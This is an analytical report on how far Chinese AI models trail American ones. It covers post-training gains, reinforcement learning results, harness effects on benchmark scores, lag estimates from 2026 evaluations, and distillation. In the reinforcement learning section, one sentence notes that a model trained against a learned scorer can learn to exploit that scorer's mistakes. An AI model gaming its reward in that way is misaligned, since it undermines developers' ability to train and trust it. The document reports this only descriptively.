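Compute may soon provide research labour directly, since a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. In April 2026, Ho thought this benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capabilities could then grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

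## Abilities already in a model that later training brings out

Most published rates of algorithmic progress leave out much of the gain from post-training. This omission affects estimates of a lead because a developer can sometimes raise a finished model's scores sharply with little extra computation. Latent abilities are those that a trained model does not yet show in tests but could show after a little further training, or with better prompting or tools. A developer whose models have many latent abilities can catch up or pull ahead without buying more chips.

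A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can be made to do, because a model that fails a problem might solve it with a different prompt, better tools or more time. The exceptions are problems where the model guessed correctly or had seen the answer in training. Closing the gap between the score and what the model can do often takes little compute, because the model has already learned facts and methods from trillions of tokens in pre-training, and later training mostly changes which of them it uses. Fine-tuning a model on a thousandth as many tokens takes about a thousandth as much compute.

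### Four ways to get more out of a model

Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of selected examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. It changes the model's parameters, which changes what the model does by default. A base model, which has only been through pre-training, may follow a question with more questions, but after fine-tuning it answers the question.

Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but the model learns from its own attempts. This method works best on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same score every time, and that flattery doesn't affect the score. A second model, trained on human preferences, can score the answers instead, but the model in training can learn to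 exploit the scorer's mistakes. Essays and advice mostly need this second kind of scoring.

GRPO, DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning, strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage over the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

In reinforcement learning, if all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes. With 16 answers per question, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 15 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.16 percent chance.

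Longer reasoning at run time, tools and scaffolding all leave a model's parameters unchanged. In longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which takes more computation per answer. Tools include calculators and search engines. Scaffolding is software around the model that splits up a task, stores notes and feeds results back in. On a hard test covering 100 fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 percent with tools, over three points more than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

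### How large the gains were in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques of all these kinds and compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and maths, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from the tools was more than 20×.

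| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26× on one set of language tests, lower elsewhere | none | 5–50× |
| Chain of thought | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Agent that plans, keeps notes and retries (LATS) | over 10× on one coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
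| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26× on one maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques gave gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, gains of 5× and 20× equal about 7 and 13 months of growth. Adding those months to a lead would be a mistake, because most of the techniques help with only a few tasks, whereas more pre-training helps with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results, had little confidence in any single figure, and could not tell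 how much several techniques would give together.

### The step to reasoning models

DeepSeek published the clearest example of a large jump from a single base model. It took DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning directly, without fine-tuning it first. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. When DeepSeek had the model answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7 percent with no further training. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 instead of 77.9 percent, the figure in an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.)

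The training settings show that this took little compute. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached the length limit, they would have totaled about 210 billion tokens, which is 1.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion used in pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must write each answer before learning from it, but the total is still at most a few percent of pre-training. DeepSeek used the same numbers of questions and answers in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, the more polished model it released. Epoch AI's earlier reconstruction of R1's training assumed 128 times as many answers per step, so its estimate of 2 trillion tokens was probably far too high.

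Some of R1-Zero's gain came from longer answers rather than better parameters. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, accuracy jumped along with length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from each. The developer pays for the training once but for the thinking with every answer, and extended thinking made Claude's answers 10 to 20 times as long. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous version with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

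Epoch AI used curves of score against compute, like those it uses for undisclosed training runs, to estimate the total gain from later training. For OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o, the gain was about 9× on hard science questions. Across all the models and benchmarks tested, it ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×, for probably less than 20 percent more training compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of growth, and the full range is zero to 20 months. The gain was small or absent on about a tenth of the benchmarks, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

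Some people reject converting the gains from reasoning training into effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. Epoch AI concedes part of this, because there may not be enough text in the world for the pre-training run needed to match a very large gain. But the conversion is still useful where a larger model without reasoning training could reach the same score.

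Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the step in the trend over time. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

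The three measures that accelerated consist largely of maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Developers also changed several things at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to reasoning training alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, some five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Whatever the cause, a faster pace means that the same gap in scores represents a shorter lead. The 7.4-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in December 2025 equals 11 months of progress at the old pace and 6 at the new one.

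### One model, two scores

The same model can also score very differently depending on its harness, the software that presents a test to the model and passes back its answers. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

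The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In this test, the model's memory between moves mattered more than how long it reasoned about each one.

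An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same effect. It scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI then tripled the score by turning on two settings, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official score had therefore understated the ability of a model that was already on the market.

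ARC Prize uses standard conditions to compare models fairly, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a developer can get out of its own model, so neither harness gives the only correct score. But it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. An estimate of the American lead would contain the same mistake if it compared an American model in its developer's own software with a Chinese model in a standard harness.

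### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If later training only brings out what is already in a model, then pre-training sets the ceiling. If it can create new abilities, a developer could get past the limits of its base model. Researchers test this by giving a model many tries. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each try,

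pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts (pass@1) has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has made existing solutions more likely without increasing the number of problems the model can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions further trained with reinforcement learning, on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, after 450 training steps.

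| Maths problems | One try, base → trained | 256 tries, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| Similar but unseen | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate benchmark | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

On AIME 2024, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that, with 256 tries, the trained models all scored within two points of the base model on the training problems, and one scored slightly higher than the base model.

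With hundreds of tries, a model may also reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. However, another language model judged the reasoning, and its mistakes could affect the result, although the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

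Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's reasoning for 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on an easier maths test and found at least one sound solution for 24. They saw the same pattern in code, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests. Wen and colleagues' theory shows that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. This doesn't settle the matter either, because it explains how training strengthens good reasoning the model already produces sometimes, but not how reasoning it never produces could appear.

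Training on tasks with tools may widen the range of problems a model can solve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 tries per question, each of up to five rounds, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five if training had no effect. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the trained model solved three that the base model missed and missed three that it solved.

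The comparison with fine-tuning is firmer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same training questions, and it solved only 73. Nine questions could be solved only by the model trained by reinforcement learning, and one only by the fine-tuned model. But Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the base model already used, particularly in how it combined what it had found.

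Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by arithmetic went on to solve longer problems with structures they had not met in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them it achieved nothing, even though the model had mastered each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero on most maths problems that required a new strategy.

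When a model produces no correct answers to learn from, a better starting point often solves the problem. One experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) asked models for the result of several text operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 percent. Supervised training first raised accuracy to 40–48 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61 percent with half as much training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by having a teacher guide the model on problems at the limit of its ability. Because the teacher supplies information the base model lacked, this isn't evidence that trial and error alone can do the same.

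A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning can't add anything. In practice, a solution that turns up once in a million tries is of no use until training makes it common. For the small models that researchers have studied, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and sometimes teaches a model to combine skills. This evidence is less informative about frontier models, because Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result, and leading American companies now put over half their compute into post-training.

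### What latent ability does to a lead

Greater reliability matters a great deal to estimates of a lead, even if it adds no new ability. Most benchmarks and most users give a model one try, so a rise in its success rate from 10 to 42 percent looks like a new ability whatever caused it.

Suppose a follower trails by seven months, and neither side has yet taken a training step worth ten months of progress, roughly Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning. If the follower takes the step first, it appears to be three months ahead. If the leader takes it first, its lead appears to be 17 months. Once both have taken it, the lead is seven months again. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the step would either change nothing or shift the lead by 20 months in either direction. Any shift would appear only on tasks where reasoning helps.

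Such a jump can happen within weeks. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, though it had begun work on reasoning before V3 came out. The follower needs a good base model, and some base models respond better to reinforcement learning than others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that it has given poorer results on Meta's Llama models than on Qwen. An analyst therefore can't assume that every developer with enough chips would get the same jump.

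A leader can make the same jump in private and delay the release. In either case, a training run that uses a few percent of the pre-training compute is too small to stand out from a developer's ordinary research and requires no new data center. Chip counts become more informative when a developer scales up reinforcement learning or when millions of people want long answers.

Outsiders can measure some of the latent ability in open models, including many of the best Chinese ones, by applying the best published methods. Only the developers can run the full range of such experiments on most of the leading American models. Estimates based on released models are therefore more likely to miss latent ability in American models, although Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

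## Lags read off released models

An analyst can check an estimate built from chips and algorithms against the models both sides have released. The observed lag is the time since the leader's released models first matched the score of the follower's best model. Measuring it requires no guess about anyone's training compute or efficiency, whereas the compute-implied lead of about 12 months depends on estimates of a sixteenfold ratio and fifteenfold yearly growth. Most of the lags published for China in 2026 were shorter than 12 months, but they ranged from just over one month to ten.

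### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with the ECI, its combined score from many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, it takes the best score any Chinese model had reached and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

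The lag depends heavily on when it is measured. In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. That beat the 144.0 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leading American model, had scored four months earlier, but fell short of OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. No Chinese model passed o3 that year, so by late December the lag had doubled to more than eight months.

The scores are uncertain by several months' worth of progress. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point is worth a little under a month. The 90 percent interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which covers five months of progress. The interval covers seven months for GPT-5.2 and more than eleven for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If the errors for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 are independent, the gap of about six months between them could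 be anything from three to twelve months. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because the two scores are based on many of the same tests. The seven-month average lag is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a single pair of scores.

### Readings from 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and, like Epoch AI, estimated a single capability score for each model from all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, about the level of GPT-5 from August 2025, and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

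The UK government's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July, estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its estimates may slightly understate their ability.

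The two governments then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it shows a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from this second test alone, so it has a wider interval than the others. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that the joint assessment puts Kimi K3 closer to six months behind, which is his interpretation of the results.

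Other comparisons are in percentages. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 percent gap in October on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

Two later results look less favourable for China. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47.

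The table also includes Epoch AI's 2026 figures for open-weight models and a comparison of public and private tests from Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models is close to the lag of Chinese ones.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | American and Chinese models on the ECI | 7 months on average (4–14) |
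| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models on the ECI | 4 months on average, 8 points |
| 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena ratings | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Hindustan Times | Chinese models before GLM-5.2 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
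| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months on Artificial Analysis, 4.4–5.3 on the ECI |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, cyber only | step 17 of 32, against 28.5 |
| October 2026 | The Straits Times | LiveBench scores | 3 percent |
| By November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis index | 47 against 65 points |

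### Why percentages and months can disagree

A percentage gap compares the leader's and follower's scores on the same day, while a lag is the time between the dates they reached the same score. How the two relate depends on how fast the leader has been improving. Suppose the leader's best score on some test is 50 in January, 70 in May and 72 in November. A follower that reaches 50 in May and 70 in November goes from 29 percent lower to 3 percent lower, but from four months behind to six. It would be accurate to report either that the gap had almost closed or that it had grown by half.

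Something similar happened on the ECI. In late December 2025 the best American model led the best Chinese one by almost nine points and more than eight months. Since January 2026 closed models have led open-weight ones by an average of eight points but only four months. That is a pace of 24 points a year, well above the long-run 14, which would make sense if the American frontier had just made a large jump. After such a jump, the follower is still only a few months behind the leader's previous model but scores far below the new one. GLM-5.2 was in this position in June. Hindustan Times reports that a comparable Western model was only about four months old, yet Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 17 percent higher.

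Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. The top Arena ratings are around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points. At that gap, voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. That gap is about 3 percent if one compares the scores, or 14 percent if one compares the marks each model lost.

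The same difference in ability also produces a smaller gap in percentage scores when both models approach the top of a test. Under the ECI formula, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the 7.4-point ECI gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gives scores of about 69 and 31 percent if the test's difficulty lies midway between the two models' abilities. If the difficulty is 15 points below the weaker model's ability, the scores are about 99 and 96 percent.

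LiveBench scores aren't that close to the ceiling, so saturation probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the test's slope is somewhere between those of ARC-AGI and the flatter WeirdML, the 2.3-mark gap corresponds to one or two ECI points, or at most about two months. DeepSeek was close to the leaders on that test, but only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and other tests from the same year give much longer lags.

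### Releases in steps

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. scaling01 describes dating the lag from the leader's next model above that score, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line through all the leader's models. For Kimi K3, the neighbouring models on the ECI gave a lag of four to five months, while the trend lines gave six months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the neighbouring models gave 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend lines gave 2.9 months.

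Trend lines avoid the jumps but hide a recent change of pace. scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. By November 2026 the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so part of that gap may be due to the new method.

The steps also bias the figures reported in the news. A lag drops on the day the follower releases a record model and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Journalists and analysts write about the gap mostly when a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3 could therefore have a lag of four or five months on its release day even if the average over the year is six or seven. Epoch AI's procedure avoids this bias because it counts every day equally.

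### Tests that developers can prepare for

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and estimated a lag of eight months. It gives DeepSeek's score as 800 plus or minus 28. The American frontier had climbed about 460 points in eight months, so the statistical error is about half a month, roughly a twelfth of the six-month difference made by the choice of benchmarks.

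Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across more models. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese labs teach to the test, perhaps unintentionally. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, defines the deliberate version, "benchmaxxing", as focusing a model on test sets until its real-world performance differs meaningfully from its scores.

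CAISI's individual results show why tuning is hard to prove.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (maths, public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (software, secret) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, mostly secret) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber, from a public platform) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

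DeepSeek's model does well on the public maths and science tests and poorly on the secret ones, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it for the public tests. But all three models score near the maximum on the maths and science tests, so those tests could hardly show a large gap. DeepSeek's model is also far behind on the cyber benchmark, even though its challenges come from a public platform. The model may just be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Both Chinese and American developers want good scores, so tuning shortens the measured lag only if Chinese developers do more of it.

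A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which scores to publish. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent and that none tested cyber skills or long texts. When Epoch AI ran its own difficult maths benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming problems, which helps explain why Kimi K3's lag was much shorter on that index than on the ECI.

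Independent testers can't solve the problem by keeping one good set of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to compare all past models on a single set, because every benchmark is a product of its era. But replacing tests can change the measured gap. Artificial Analysis recently added benchmarks, including one for how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models fell further behind on them. The new tests may have exposed an existing weakness, in which case the earlier gap was also larger than the index showed.

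### Models that developers hold back

All these lags count from the release date, when the leader may already have had the model for months. eWeek reports that at a Beijing conference in January 2026, Zhipu AI's co-founder Tang Jie said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. According to Interconnects, Zhipu probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

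To measure the lag between finished models, an analyst has to correct for both sides' delays:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

ChinaTalk makes this correction by adding two months to Epoch AI's average of seven. The two months are the author's personal estimate, but a few known cases suggest that the size is reasonable. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Alibaba's Qwen3 fell short of o3 in July 2025, when o3 had been available for three months but public knowledge for seven. (OpenAI may have continued to improve the model in between.)

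According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it on 7 April in a restricted programme called Glasswing and never released it to the general public. Fable 5, a publicly available model with about the same estimated ECI score, followed in June. The delay between staff access and release was therefore six weeks if measured to the restricted launch, or three and a half months if measured to Fable 5. The February date is also uncertain, because the version that staff first used may have differed from the one Anthropic later tested and described.

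Tang's remark concerns a different quantity from ChinaTalk's correction. The observed lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level. If OpenAI has a far better model in private today, that doesn't change the observed lag, but it increases the distance the follower still has to cover, and with it the forward-looking lead. The lag in released models can therefore stay at seven months while the gap widens in the way Tang described. Tang's view changed within months, though. In June, just after Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early the next year, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

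### How the quoted figure moved

DeepSeek's R1 persuaded many people in January 2025 that China had nearly caught up. Its ECI score of 139.3 was between those of OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, and o1, released one month earlier. The lag then grew as OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited external data indicating that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Chinese researchers estimated a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years.

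Most lags quoted in the spring were between six and twelve months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's trend lines were moving apart while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI, as an American government body, might have a political agenda. CAISI's preference for secret tests could explain the difference just as well. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

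Two Chinese releases then brought the estimates down. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time but still behind the American frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap in benchmark scores fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, Interconnects cut its estimate of the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag.

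The strongest claims went beyond the evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's release, and Axios soon contrasted the model with Amodei's estimate from ten weeks earlier. But Amodei had been talking about cyber capabilities, and the joint government assessment found Kimi K3 far behind in those, so its high rank on general indexes didn't refute him.

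Kimi K3's rank didn't last either. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Other estimates stayed low for a while. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's figure in September, and Bloomberg Intelligence announced its record low of 3 percent in early October.

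In late November Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. That figure is a projection, and the measured evidence for a widening gap is weaker. The Artificial Analysis scores reflect both new American models and the change in method. Tom's Hardware also cites a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which appears to be Barry's result for cyber skills alone. That result is at the upper end of the four to seven months UK AISI found in July, but Barry used different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

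## How copying from the leader's models changes the estimate

Chinese models trail American ones by about half the time that the gap in computing power predicts. ChinaTalk reports that IFP expects America's sixteenfold compute advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months equals the lag that 80,000 Hours reports for the best Chinese models.

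The lag in months is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so half of a sixteenfold gap is a factor of four (4 × 4 = 16). 80,000 Hours therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. IFP calibrated its estimate on experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce evidence. The estimate happens to account for the whole shortfall, which is a reason for some suspicion. If it is right, everything else that could affect the lag, from Chinese inventions to an error in the 13-month figure, must cancel out.

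### How much there is to explain

The size of the shortfall depends on the ratio of compute *R*, the yearly growth factor *g* of effective compute, and the observed lag:

factor left to explain = *R* ÷ *g*^(lag in months ÷ 12)

The term after the division sign is how much the leader's effective compute has grown since its models were at the follower's current level. If that growth is fourfold and the ratio is 16, the follower is getting four times as much out of its compute as the leader, which needs an explanation. IFP converts a ratio of 16 into 13 months, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. In the table, one or two inputs change at a time.

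| Inputs | Compute-implied lead | Observed lag | Months to explain | Factor to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's figures, as ChinaTalk reports them | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Growth of 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold | 14.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Growth of 50-fold a year | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Lag of nine months, to allow for unreleased American models | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Ratio of 10 and lag of eight months | 10.8 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

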